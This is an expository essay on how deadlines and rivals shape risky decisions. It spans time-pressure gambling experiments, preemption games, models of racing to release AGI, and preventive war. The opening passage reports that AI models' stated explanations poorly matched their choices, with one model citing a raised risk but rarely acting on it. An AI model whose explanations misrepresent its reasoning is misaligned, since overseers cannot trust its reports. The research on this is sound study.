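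The models' explanations were a poor guide to their choices. In cases where a model had skipped the evidence, Tafveez raised the stated chance of a problem to 70%. Sonnet mentioned the higher chance in more than 90% of its new explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

These were single prompts that stated the option to look for evidence and set no deadline. The results show how four models weigh evidence against what they must give up to get it, but not whether a model would think to look for evidence on its own or would hurry under a deadline.

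### Decisions that people make only once

A one-time decision is more like the early rounds of the Oprea experiment than the late ones. In the first 20 rounds, students in the Medium and High treatments invested at 13% to 18% below the best value. By the threshold formula, that would reduce expected earnings by 7% to 11%. The error on a first attempt may be larger, since these figures average over 20 rounds and the students had already practised.

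The traders' results suggest that professional experience does not guarantee better timing. Practice with the task itself raised the High group's average to the optimum, but the standard deviation of students' average mark-ups rose from 21% of cost in the first 20 rounds to 82% in the last 20, so some students ended up far from the best threshold.

The students also got unusually good feedback. After investing, they could watch the project's value until the opportunity expired and see what they would have gained by waiting. They waited for a higher value after investing too early and accepted a lower one after missing a chance. Someone who makes a real decision only once rarely sees what the other choice would have brought, and has no next round to apply the lesson.

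The little feedback people get can mislead them. If the satellite team launches on Friday with a 10% chance of a defect, the launch will succeed nine times in ten. After a success, the team will probably conclude that it was right not to wait, even if the tests were well worth the risk of losing its place.

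## What deadlines do to risk-taking

When researchers give people only a few seconds to choose between gambles, the time pressure increases risk-taking in some experiments and reduces it in others. The effect depends partly on whether people stand to win or to lose.

### Choosing between gambles in seconds

In a typical experiment, someone chooses between a sure €10 and a 50% chance of €20, or between a sure loss of €10 and a 50% chance of losing €20. Other experiments use mixed gambles, in which the same bet can bring a gain or a loss. With plenty of time, people usually take the sure gain but are much more willing to gamble to avoid a sure loss. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains this by assuming that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, and that each extra euro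 gained or lost matters less than the one before. Losing €20 therefore hurts less than twice as much as losing €10, so the gamble looks better than the sure loss.

Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011), in *Tempus Fugit*, gave 176 students in Amsterdam either four seconds for each choice or a minute, which was far more than they needed. When both options were worth the same on average, hurried students took the sure gain about as often as the others (72% versus 74%). But they accepted the sure loss more often (60% versus 47%), so hurrying made them more cautious about losses. The published version of *Tempus Fugit* reports the same pattern across two experiments.

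Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, found the opposite for losses. They ran four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Some participants had to answer within 7 seconds, while others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering. The hurried group gambled in 53% of choices about losses, compared with 46% for the group that waited. In choices about gains, the hurried group gambled 61% of the time and the group that waited 67%.

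Two smaller studies contradict Kirchler and colleagues on both gains and losses. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, Wegier and Spaniol (2015) gave each of 40 students a time limit that would have cut off the slowest quarter of that student's practice answers. Under pressure, they gambled less over losses (32% against 38%) and more over gains (40% against 34%), though the difference for gains could be due to chance. In *Time Pressure Reverses Risk Preferences*, Saqib and Chan reported a complete reversal in four online experiments. In one, a seven-second limit cut the share of people choosing a sure $50 over an even chance of $100 from 96% to 37%, and raised the share accepting a sure loss from 40% to 63%. That shift is far larger than any of the others, and the money was hypothetical.

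Kocher and Trautmann later returned to mixed gambles with other colleagues in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* (Kocher, Schindler and colleagues, 2018). They gave 379 students in Munich two sets of 12 choices, with 120 seconds for one set and 80 for the other. The shorter limit barely changed the students' choices.

| Experiment | People | Time limit | Gambling over gains | Gambling over losses | Mixed gambles |
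|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher and colleagues, Amsterdam | 176 students | 4 seconds a choice | No change | Less | More refusals when a bet adds a possible loss, more acceptances when it adds a possible gain |
| Kirchler and colleagues | About 1,700 students and members of the public | 7 seconds, compared with a forced wait | Less | More | No change |
| Wegier and Spaniol | 40 students | Set for each person | Perhaps more | Less | Not tested |
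| Saqib and Chan | 586 online participants | 7 seconds, or 25 for a longer scenario | Much more | Much less | Not tested |
| Kocher and colleagues, Munich | 379 students | 80 or 120 seconds for 12 choices | Not tested | Not tested | Almost no change |

Other studies also disagree. Young, Goodie and colleagues (2012), in *Decision making under time pressure, modeled in a prospect theory framework*, asked people what sure amount they considered as good as a bet, and found that time pressure made bets with only gains more attractive. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, reports that most studies find more risk-seeking over gains. But *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* found less risk-seeking over gains and more over losses, as Kirchler and colleagues did, and notes that there is still no consensus. On mixed gambles, time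 pressure made the Amsterdam students more sensitive to a possible loss, whereas Chan and Saqib, in *Loss Aversion Attenuates Under Time Pressure*, argue that it makes people less sensitive.

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison group. In their last experiment, Kirchler and colleagues added a group with no time rule. That group gambled over losses 45% of the time, the same rate as the group with a seven-second limit, while people who had to wait 20 seconds did so 40% of the time. The gap therefore came from the forced wait, which made people more cautious. This doesn't fully explain the conflict, because the Amsterdam experiment also compared hurried people with unhurried ones and found that the hurried ones were more cautious over losses. Its harsher four-second limit may have mattered.

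Hurrying made people less consistent. An inconsistent participant might take a sure €4 instead of a gamble, then choose the same gamble over a sure €4.50. In the four experiments by Kirchler and colleagues, 17% to 29% of hurried participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 3% to 15% of those who had to wait.

### The people who run out of time

People who miss the time limit leave no choice to record, so researchers often drop them from the analysis. This is harmless only if they would have chosen like everyone else.

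The Munich experiment could test this because every student made choices both with and without time pressure. Ninety of the 379 students ran out of time at least once. Without time pressure, these 90 took longer and chose better than the rest. They were also less likely to choose a gamble that offered a small chance of winning but a worse average result than the alternative (47% of the time, against 61% for the others).

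If Kocher and colleagues had dropped everyone who ran out of time, pressure would have appeared to raise risk-taking by 3.4 percentage points. The unhurried students chose the tempting gamble 57.4% of the time, and the hurried students who met the limit chose it 60.8% of the time. With everyone's answers included, the rise was 0.4 points. Nearly all of the apparent effect would have come from excluding the careful students.

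But dropouts cannot explain every result. The Amsterdam researchers lost at most eight students from any measure based on single timed choices. Even if all eight had been in the hurried group and would have gambled every time, that group would still have accepted the sure loss about 55% of the time, well above the unhurried group's 47%.

Under time pressure, the slow students in Munich did as well on the early questions as they had without it. They then ran short of time, and each unanswered question counted as the worst possible result. With those included, their average loss under pressure was €2.29 a question, compared with €1.22 for students who finished. The slow students would have done better to spend less time on each question, even if that made their choices somewhat less accurate.

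A similar gap can appear in real records. A list of spacecraft that launched to Mars in March 2016 would leave out InSight, whose managers decided not to launch then. Studying only the missions that met their windows would miss some of the most careful teams.

Kocher and colleagues also reviewed 15 earlier experiments and judged that only one, the psychologist Jerome Busemeyer's 1985 study, combined substantial time pressure with no likely selection problem. They list it as finding more caution over gains and less over losses, but Saqib and Chan describe its result as the opposite. They also list Nursimulu and Bossaerts's *Risk and Reward Preferences under Time Pressure* (2014) as finding that pressure reduces caution. However, the paper's own summary says that dislike of variable payoffs fell as the time allowed rose from one second to five, so people were most cautious when most hurried.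 Counting the published studies on each side is therefore a poor way to settle the question.

### When the chance itself is ending

In the last round of a game, players may have plenty of time to think but no more chances to play.

The best-known example comes from racetracks. Kahneman and Tversky cited an observation that people bet more on long shots as the day goes on, and suggested that bettors who had not come to terms with their losses were trying to win them back. The track keeps part of every stake, so by the last race most bettors are behind, and a long shot may be the only bet they can afford that would let them break even.

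Economists dispute whether this happens. Early studies of American races reported a last-race effect, but Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers later analysed more than six million starts by American racehorses and found little support for it. Betting odds are also indirect evidence because they combine everyone's bets, so they don't show whether the people choosing long shots are the ones who have lost money.

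*Are Longshots Only for Losers?*, a 2016 paper by Craig McKenzie and colleagues, describes laboratory games that simulated a day at the races. Participants chose the long shot more often in the last round, even when they were ahead. A separate group, led by Cai Xing, reported more risk-taking in the last round of investment games and attributed it to a wish for an emotionally rewarding ending.

A last chance can be a good reason to act, as Bernanke found for the final period of an investment. But it gives no reason to prefer the riskier of two projects with the same average return. If the satellite team could choose between two rockets, being on its last launch would not make the less reliable rocket a better choice.

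An approaching deadline can also attract people to a worse option. In *The Mere Urgency Effect* (2018), Meng Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee gave people a choice between tasks with different rewards. More people chose the task with the lower reward when it had a shorter completion window, even though the shorter window gave them no good reason to prefer it. The effect was stronger among people who considered themselves busy, and weaker when the researchers drew attention to the rewards at the moment of choice.

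These experiments tested which task people chose, not how much danger they accepted. But choosing tasks by their deadlines can lead a team to accept more danger, even if nobody on it likes risk. If the satellite team spends its last days on launch paperwork because the forms are due on Thursday, it may never get round to the strange sensor reading, which has no due date.

### Breaking even, avoiding a loss and having decided

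People may take risks near an ending because they care about reaching a target, such as breaking even, as well as about how much they win or lose. Economists call this target an aspiration level. In one choice in the Amsterdam experiment, students could either receive €2 or €4, depending on chance, or take a bet with a 75% chance of winning €8 and a 25% chance of losing €6. The bet was worth €1.80 more on average, but it was the only option that could lose money. In another choice, they could either lose €11 or €14, depending on chance, or take a bet with a 15% chance of winning €8 and an 85% chance of losing €17. That bet was worth €1.80 less on average, but it was the only way to come out ahead.

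Across choices like these, pressure made students about 17 percentage points more likely to refuse the good bet and 25 points more likely to take the bad one. A wish to end up at or above zero explains both changes, but a general taste for risk or a general fear of loss would not. Students who made one error also tended to make the other.

But this explanation fails for pure losses. Someone choosing between a sure loss of €10 and a 50% chance of losing €20 can break even only by gambling. If hurried students had cared mainly about breaking even, they should have gambled more, but they gambled less. The Munich experiment then found almost no effect of pressure on mixed gambles. The last-round results are also a problem for this explanation, because players who were already ahead had nothing to win back.

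Prospect theory offers a different explanation. If each additional euro lost hurts less than the one before, people facing a loss should be willing to take risks even when no bet can get them back to zero. Suppose a bettor is €90 down and has €10 left. A €10 bet at 9 to 1 could recover the whole loss, so both explanations can account for its appeal. If the longest odds available are 5 to 1, no bet can recover the loss, and only prospect theory explains why the bettor might still take the long shot.

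On this account, a deadline encourages risk by making inaction look like a loss. If the satellite team describes waiting as "losing our place" rather than "keeping the satellite safe", the launch looks like a gamble to avoid a loss. Even with no time limit, students in Amsterdam gambled about twice as often over losses (53% of the time) as over gains (26%).

Experiments disagree on whether hurrying strengthens this tendency. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* supports the view of Kirchler and colleagues that it does. Saqib and Chan think that hurried people instead compare each outcome with the most extreme one on offer. A sure $50 then feels like $50 less than the possible $100, and a sure loss of $50 feels like a partial escape from a larger loss. In their second experiment, they told participants that the chance of winning the $100 was 50%. Hurried people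 put it at 72% on average, and unhurried people at 49%. But participants gave these estimates after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice.

The third explanation is that people think differently once they have decided. In *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), the political scientists Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney argue that people who believe war is imminent stop weighing whether to fight and start thinking about how to win. The title refers to the river Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, which committed him to civil war. Johnson and Tierney say this change in thinking brings several biases, above all overconfidence.

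In one experiment, the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney asked some people to weigh up a decision they had not yet made and others to plan how to carry out a decision they had already made. Both groups then judged how much pressing a button controlled a light. The planners were more likely to believe they controlled the light when they did not.

This supports the claim that planning can inflate confidence, but the experiment did not test deadlines. A deadline might cause the change earlier, because people have to start preparing before they have finished deciding. If the satellite team books its launch crew on Monday, it may see a second strange reading on Thursday as an obstacle to Friday's launch instead of a reason to reconsider it. The Rubicon account therefore explains why people stick with a risky plan better than it explains why they chose it.

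Some researchers also tested simple remedies, most of which directed attention to the outcomes. When the Amsterdam researchers displayed the average value of each bet, students made each of the two errors with mixed gambles about 12 percentage points less often, whether or not they were hurried. Saqib and Chan had some participants think about the purpose of everyday actions before choosing, and the reversal disappeared. Reminding people of the rewards also weakened the mere urgency effect.

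### From seconds to weeks

The participants in these gambling experiments chose alone, mostly within seconds, and knew the odds, whereas launch managers and governments usually have days or weeks, work in groups and have to estimate the odds themselves. The Amsterdam students earned about €17 on average. We can't infer from these experiments how much a month's deadline would change a committee's decision.

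Whether people know the odds may matter a great deal. In a second experiment, Wegier and Spaniol had 49 students learn about each gamble by drawing sample outcomes from it before they chose. Time pressure had no overall effect on how often they gambled, but it cut the average number of samples from 12.9 to 8.6. This experiment is closer to the satellite team's problem, since the team also has to decide how much to find out before it acts. The result suggests that a deadline can do harm by leading people to act on less information, even if it doesn't make them bolder. The smaller samples did not noticeably change the students' choices, but a team that skips a test could miss a critical fault.

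Kocher and colleagues point out that people choose their jobs, so those who cope badly with deadlines may avoid work with many of them. Professionals might therefore handle pressure better than students, although employers would struggle to identify these people in advance. In the Munich experiment, reasoning tests, a confidence questionnaire, students' unhurried habits and a few background measures together explained at most 14% of the variation in how well people chose under pressure.

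Groups may behave differently from individuals. Members can divide up the work and catch one another's mistakes, or they can reassure one another that the date is fixed. Experiments on individuals can't show which is more likely.

The laboratory results apply best to short decisions made within a longer one. A team may have a month to prepare and still get a new sensor reading ten minutes before launch. The experiments give good reason to expect less consistent choices under that time pressure, but no good basis for predicting whether the team will be too bold or too cautious.

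## When a rival may act first

In the cases so far, the window closed at random or on a known date. A rival chooses when to close it, based partly on what it expects the other side to do. Both sides may then hurry mainly because each expects the other to.

Suppose two firms are developing the same product. The first to release it gains 100 from sales but must pay for any harm it does. With no testing, the expected harm is 120, and each month of testing reduces it by 10. The firm that comes second gets 20, no matter when the first release happens.

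A firm with no rival would test for 12 months, until the expected harm reached zero, and gain 100. Two rivals can't wait that long. If one planned to release at month 12, the other could release a day earlier and gain almost 100, instead of 20 for releasing second. Its rival would foresee this and plan to release a day before that, and the planned dates would keep moving earlier until month 4. At that point the expected harm is 80, so the firm that releases first also gains only 20. Before month 4, a firm would gain more by releasing second, so neither wants to release first.

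Economists call this a preemption game, because each player gains by moving just before its rival. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed such games in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, summarises this early work as showing that competition brings the first move forward until leading and following yield the same payoff. In the example, each firm ends up with 20. If both had waited until month 12, one would have had 100 and the other 20. Each firm still did the best it could given what the other would do.

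The release date depends on the residual value of the opportunity, which is what the second firm gets after a rival has taken it. If the second firm got 60, the rivals would test until month 8. If it got nothing, they would release at month 2, when the first firm only breaks even. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) describes this extreme case, in which two identical firms compete for a prize that goes entirely to the first. The option value of waiting disappears, and one of them acts as soon as there is any profit in it.

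### An experiment with rivals

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, who studied students investing alone in *Learning to wait*, also ran an experiment in which students had rivals. For *Preemption Games* (2008), they recruited 72 undergraduates in Santa Cruz. Each student played ten rounds alone, then 25 rounds in groups of three. The researchers reshuffled the groups every round, which produced 600 three-person contests.

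A project's value started at 50 and then moved at random, as in the earlier experiment, until the opportunity expired. Each student had a private cost of investing, drawn at random between 50 and 80. In a group of three, the first to invest received the project's value minus their own cost, and the other two received nothing. The opportunity lasted about half a minute on average for half the students and about a minute for the other half.

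In theory, students should invest much sooner when they have rivals. A student with a cost of 50 who is playing alone should wait until the project is worth 75 if opportunities are short-lived, or 90 if they last longer. With two rivals, the same student should wait for a value of no more than 60 in either case, because the threat of losing the project to a rival is so strong that it hardly matters how soon the opportunity would otherwise expire.

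The students behaved much as predicted. Playing alone, they invested at a median value of about 80 when opportunities were short-lived and 87 when they lasted longer. In groups of three, the median was 66 or 67 in both cases. The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the contests, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5%. When the student with the middle cost beat the one with the lowest, their costs were usually close, with a median gap of 2.5.

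The theory was less accurate on details. Most students seemed to aim for the same profit whatever their cost, at first 7 or 8 points, whereas the theory predicts that they should accept about 1 point less profit for every 3 points of extra cost. Ignoring their cost lost them very little money. Their target also fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points a round, although the theory predicts no change, so practice against rivals made them hastier. When the same researchers studied students investing alone, practice had made them more patient.

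In the journal version, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) conclude that competition "drastically lowers" the value at which people invest. That is good evidence that people respond to the threat of preemption. But the software did not allow anyone to invest at a loss, so the experiment can't show whether people would accept an expected loss to avoid coming second. Students learned what their rivals had done only after the round ended, and then met new rivals, so they could not hold back visibly in the hope that their rivals would do the same.

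### Why rivals sometimes wait longer

Rivals may also delay longer than a single firm would, if each can see and respond to what the other does. Weeds shows how this can happen when two firms decide when to begin research toward the same patent. A firm pays to set up its project and then makes the discovery at a random time. The value of the patent rises and falls in the meantime.

In the release example, the first firm to act takes the prize, whereas in Weeds's model it only begins looking for it. Over a range of patent values, its rival responds by starting at once, so the first firm gets almost no lead and has paid the set-up cost for an even chance of winning.

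A firm that expects this response will wait until the patent is valuable enough to justify a two-firm race, which is later than a lone firm would begin. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay together at a moderate pace until one breaks away near the end and starts the sprint.

Under other conditions, one firm invests before the other, and competition reduces the value of waiting, as people usually expect. Even where this long delay is possible, other outcomes are too, although the delay is best for both firms. Greater uncertainty about the patent's value helps make the long delay achievable.

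Weeds's result therefore depends on what the first move achieves and how quickly the rival can respond. Her model fits starting a research programme fairly well, but it does not fit releasing a finished product that captures the market before the rival can react.

### When both sides suffer the harm

So far, the firm that releases a dangerous product has borne the harm. Now suppose the harm falls equally on both firms, whichever of them causes it. Most people would expect such a shared catastrophe to make both firms more careful.

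| Month of release | Expected harm | First firm's gain | Second firm's gain if only the first bears the harm | Second firm's gain if both bear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | −20 | 20 | −100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 20 | −80 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 20 | −60 |
| 8 | 40 | 60 | 20 | −20 |
| 12 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

When only the first firm bears the harm, coming second is better until month 4. When both bear it, going first is better by 80 in every month, because the second firm suffers the same harm and misses most of the sales. Each firm therefore wants to release at month 0. If chance decides the order, each firm expects to lose 60 when both try to release at month 0, but would expect to gain 60 if both waited until month 12.

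If the harm were ten times larger, the first firm would expect to lose 1,100 at month 0 and the second 1,180, so going first would still be better by 80.

Formal work on AI races largely began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed. Tan, a finance researcher, applies the logic of the table to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work people can, and asks instead when a developer will release it.

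In Tan's model, two players are each deciding whether to release an AGI system. The system is safe with probability π and is worth V if it is. The first player to release pays a cost I and gets most of the value, while the second gets a share S, which Tan thinks is close to zero. If the system is not safe, both players lose D. The payoffs are

first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

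The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π). But the first player expects a profit only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where a player releases the system even though it expects to lose.

Suppose a release costs 8, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each side 100, and the second player gains nothing from the system. Going first is then better than going second if the system is worth more than 10, but it is profitable only above 35. If the system is worth 20, the first player expects to lose 12 and the second to lose 20, so each prefers to be first. If a disaster would cost each side 200, the players still release at 10 but expect a profit only above 60, so the suicide region, where they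 release at an expected loss, is wider.

The probability of disaster still matters, since releasing an unsafe system wins nothing. If the chance of safety fell to 40%, the release point would double from 10 to 20. Tan predicts that "warning shots" (serious but survivable AI disasters) will fail to deter the race because they leave the winner's advantage intact. That prediction holds only if the disaster doesn't also change the players' beliefs about their own chance of success or about each other.

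Tan also considers players who think their own system is safer than their rival's. Suppose each believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and the other's has a 70% chance. If each would lose 100 in a disaster, preventing the rival's release is worth an extra 10. This is more than the release cost of 8, so each player would go first even if the system had no commercial value. Here the size of the disaster does affect the decision, and a larger one makes the players hurry more. Both will act on the belief that their own system is safer, although at least one of them must be wrong.

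Two of Tan's remedies make going first less attractive compared with going second. One is to penalize only the player that releases an unsafe system. The penalty would have to be twice the disaster's cost to each player to produce the best joint result. Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much money against a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller penalty would still help. The other is to guarantee the second player a share of the prize. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, the share would have to be about 42%.

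Tan assumes two players who care only about average outcomes, suffer equally in a disaster and have almost nothing to gain from second place. He argues that the harm would also cancel with more than two players. The most important assumption is that if one player does not release the system, the other will. Without a release, the second player's payoff would not include the expected harm.

Tan compares an AI race with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a side that holds fire can expect peace as long as the other side also holds fire, so waiting is worth about zero. The expected damage then counts fully against a first strike. With the numbers above, a side would strike only if the prize exceeded 35, and that threshold would rise with the damage. An AI race would work the same way if waiting meant that nobody released.

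### Whether a rival answers restraint

Tan reports that Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025. They modelled the AGI race as a choice between cooperating and defecting, and found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of going first.

The two-firm example can also produce this result. Suppose that both firms bear the harm and that each must choose at the start between releasing at month 0 and testing for the full 12 months. If both test, each expects 60. A firm that rushes while the other tests expects −20, so it has no reason to rush. If both rush, each expects −60, and a firm that tests alone expects −100, so it has no reason to test. Each firm does best by making the choice it expects the other to make, so this is what game theorists call a coordination game.

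In the earlier version, the firms rushed because they could choose any date. If both are waiting for month 12, one can release at month 11, when the expected harm is only 10, and collect 90 instead of an average of 60. Its rival foresees this and plans for month 10, and each keeps moving its date earlier to beat the other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's players make one large choice, so they can't undercut each other step by step. Tan explains the disagreement by saying that Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe the situation before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is accelerating.

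The heads of two AI companies have described their own position as a coordination problem. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

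In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote these remarks and ask what makes such coordination hard. In their model, each of two firms improves its technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Progress also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

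Suppose another month of development raises a firm's own profits by 5% and lowers its rival's by 3%, while the monthly risk of disaster grows as the technology advances. When both firms advance together, each gains only about 2% a month, so both would prefer to stop together when the risk reaches 2%. But a firm that ignores its effect on the other will continue until the risk reaches 5%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if each firm can see at once when the other stops, both stop at 5%, which is later than either would prefer.

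At 5%, a firm whose rival has stopped would want to stop too, because the risk of continuing would outweigh the gain. Each firm knows this about the other, so either can stop first, confident that its rival will see it and follow. Looking ahead therefore leads both firms to stop, whereas in a preemption game it leads each player to move earlier and earlier.

Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about what a rival does after one side shows restraint. In Tan's model, a slight lead brings nearly everything, and the rival releases anyway. Fudenberg and Koh's rival notices the restraint and stops, because it is in danger too and a slight lead would bring only slightly higher profits. If a small lead really would win everything, a rival that saw its competitor stop would have a strong reason to keep going.

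### Slow news and low trust

*Racing to Ruin* then drops the assumption that each firm immediately sees when the other stops. A firm that stops still faces the danger its rival creates, and falls further behind until the rival notices. If noticing takes too long, stopping alone isn't worth it. There is then an equilibrium (a pair of plans where neither firm can do better by changing only its own) in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. There are still equilibria in which both firms stop.

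In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 25%. Racing would bring disaster in about a year on average, and the firms discount future profits by 10% a year. (The paper doesn't specify a unit of time, so years are only illustrative.) Endless racing can be self-sustaining only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. So even quite slow detection is enough to prevent endless racing if each firm is sure that the other would respond sensibly. Each still prefers the other to stop first, which causes some delay, but faster detection shortens the delay.

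Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be the kind that never stops, whatever it sees. To end the race, either one firm can stop first and hope the other follows, or both can stop on an agreed date.

Faster detection makes it easier for a firm to stop first, because a sensible rival will follow sooner. But it also makes an agreed stopping date harder to keep, because each firm is tempted to continue until it has checked that the other has stopped. That temptation is weak when checking takes years, since continuing for so long is very dangerous. When checking is quick, continuing until the check is done adds little danger, but if both firms do this, neither stops.

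The next table uses the same numerical example and assumes that each firm thinks the other has only an 8% chance of being the sensible type.

| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | What two sensible firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | They may both stop at once on an agreed date, or race forever |
| Between about 7 months and 2.3 years | They always race forever |
| Less than about 7 months | Stopping first can pay, so they no longer always race forever |

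Better monitoring can therefore make matters worse before it improves them. Cutting the detection time from three years to one would remove the only way these two firms could stop. Tan finds a similar danger in reliable inspection. It eases the pressure to race while both sides are far from finishing, but a side that learns its rival is nearly ready may release an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid losing.

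Monitoring can't fully replace trust either. In this example, if each firm gave the other less than about a 5% chance of being sensible, both would race forever, even if each could see immediately when the other stopped. These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example that even a small chance of the other firm stopping too is worth a lot. Fudenberg and Koh chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so they aren't estimates of how much trust real companies need.

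With no trust at all, their model leads to much the same advice as Tan's, because Tan considers only rivals that never stop. "If we don't do it, they will" is therefore a claim about a particular rival, and evidence can support or weaken it. Useful evidence would include whether the rival can detect a stop, how long that would take, and what it did the last time a competitor slowed down.

The model's results are also optimistic partly because it assumes that danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider the alternative, in which a dangerous technology stays dangerous after both firms stop improving it. A firm then compares its gain from continuing with only the *increase* in danger, since it faces the existing danger either way. Suppose progress adds 5% a year to a firm's profits and raises the annual risk of disaster by half a percentage point, and the firm discounts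 the future by 5% a year. If the existing annual risk is 5%, the firm is just willing to stop. If it is 15%, the firm continues, because it has less expected future profit to lose. In this version, as in Tan's model, a more dangerous situation can prolong the race.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A firm that stops developing a technology can usually start again, and it can also slow down without stopping. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper from September, allows for both. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from zero to some maximum. Safety research advances steadily at a slower rate, and there is a risk of disaster only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety. The firms can race at full speed or "pace" themselves, advancing only as fast as safety does.

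Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 10% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 6%, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. Each firm's profits then grow by 4% a year if both race and by 2% if both keep pace with safety research, so pacing lowers each firm's growth by 2 percentage points. Suppose also that being ahead of safety research carries the same annual risk of disaster however far ahead the firms are.

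- If the annual risk is below 2%, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and pacing can't last.
- Between 2% and 5%, both racing and pacing can last. Above 2% both firms prefer pacing, but a firm whose rival is certain to race does best to race too.
- Above 5%, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, so racing by both is no longer stable, whereas pacing is.

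The upper limit is 5% because a firm that drops to half speed gives up half of the 10% growth its own progress would bring. In the middle range, the outcome depends entirely on how each firm expects the other to respond. One way to sustain pacing there is for each firm to pace as long as the other does, and for both to race forever if either starts racing. The threat to race is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

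In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research, more patient firms and a higher risk of disaster all make pacing easier to sustain. Tan found that a more costly disaster does not slow the race, so the two models give opposite results on whether danger restrains rivals. Tan varies the cost of a disaster and Fudenberg and Koh vary its probability, but a higher risk helps in their model mainly because restraint by both firms is a possible outcome. These firms care only about their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier still if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

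Secrecy makes pacing harder in the middle range. AI companies use their systems internally before releasing them, so a rival may not see a burst of progress until months later. In the model, a firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead. Once its rival finds out, both race at the same top speed, so the firm keeps its entire lead. Pacing therefore lasts only if rivals discover a speed-up soon enough.

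How short the delay must be depends heavily on the risk. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 8% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a delay of about six years when the annual risk of disaster is 3%, but only about 14 months when it is 2.2%, just above the point where pacing becomes possible. Above 5%, pacing is possible however long the delay. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release. In this model, faster reporting can't do harm, because both firms are certain that the other would respond sensibly. *Racing to Ruin* shows that when they are less sure, faster news can remove one way of stopping before it provides another.

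## The argument for acting before a rival grows stronger

A state that is strong now but expects to be weaker later has a closing window in which to attack a rival. It may want to attack for this reason even if, unlike in a preemption game, moving first brings no gain in itself.

### Prevention and preemption

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes preemptive strikes from preventive war. A state makes a preemptive strike because it thinks the enemy is about to attack and wants the advantage of hitting first. It would prefer peace but believes peace is no longer possible. A state starts a preventive war because it expects the enemy to be stronger later. It could have peace for now, but chooses war to avoid fighting later on worse terms.

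In an earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy counts Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields as preemptive and its later bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as preventive.

Who fires first does not reliably show the motive for a war, since a state that wants a preventive war may provoke its rival into starting it. People also confuse "preventive" with "pre-emptive". The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns of "pre-emptive war" before one country develops superintelligent AI, but a war over a coming shift in power would be preventive in Levy's sense.

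The difference matters because a state that fears decline usually has time to try other options, unlike one that expects an attack tomorrow. The two situations become more alike as that time runs out.

### The five premises

The case for a preventive war has five premises:

1. Our power will fall relative to the rival's.
2. The rival will use its advantage against us.
3. Conflict later would be worse than conflict now.
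4. An attack now would stop the shift.
5. No agreement or counterweight would do instead.

A state can grow and still decline relative to a rival that grows faster. Sometimes the cause is easy to foresee, as with a new military railway, a large arms purchase or a first nuclear weapon. Levy thinks a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke an attack when it crosses a threshold of this kind.

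The size of the shift is harder to predict. Models of war usually assume that states know how power will change, but *Peaceful Uncertainty* has them estimate it from past and present capabilities. Shifting power still causes wars in that model, though fewer than in the usual ones. Two rivals can even both believe they are in decline, as Levy suggests France and Prussia may have before their war of 1870. Unless they are measuring different kinds of power, at least one of them must be wrong. A decline may also be temporary, as British leaders expected theirs to be when they chose to appease Germany in the mid-1930s.

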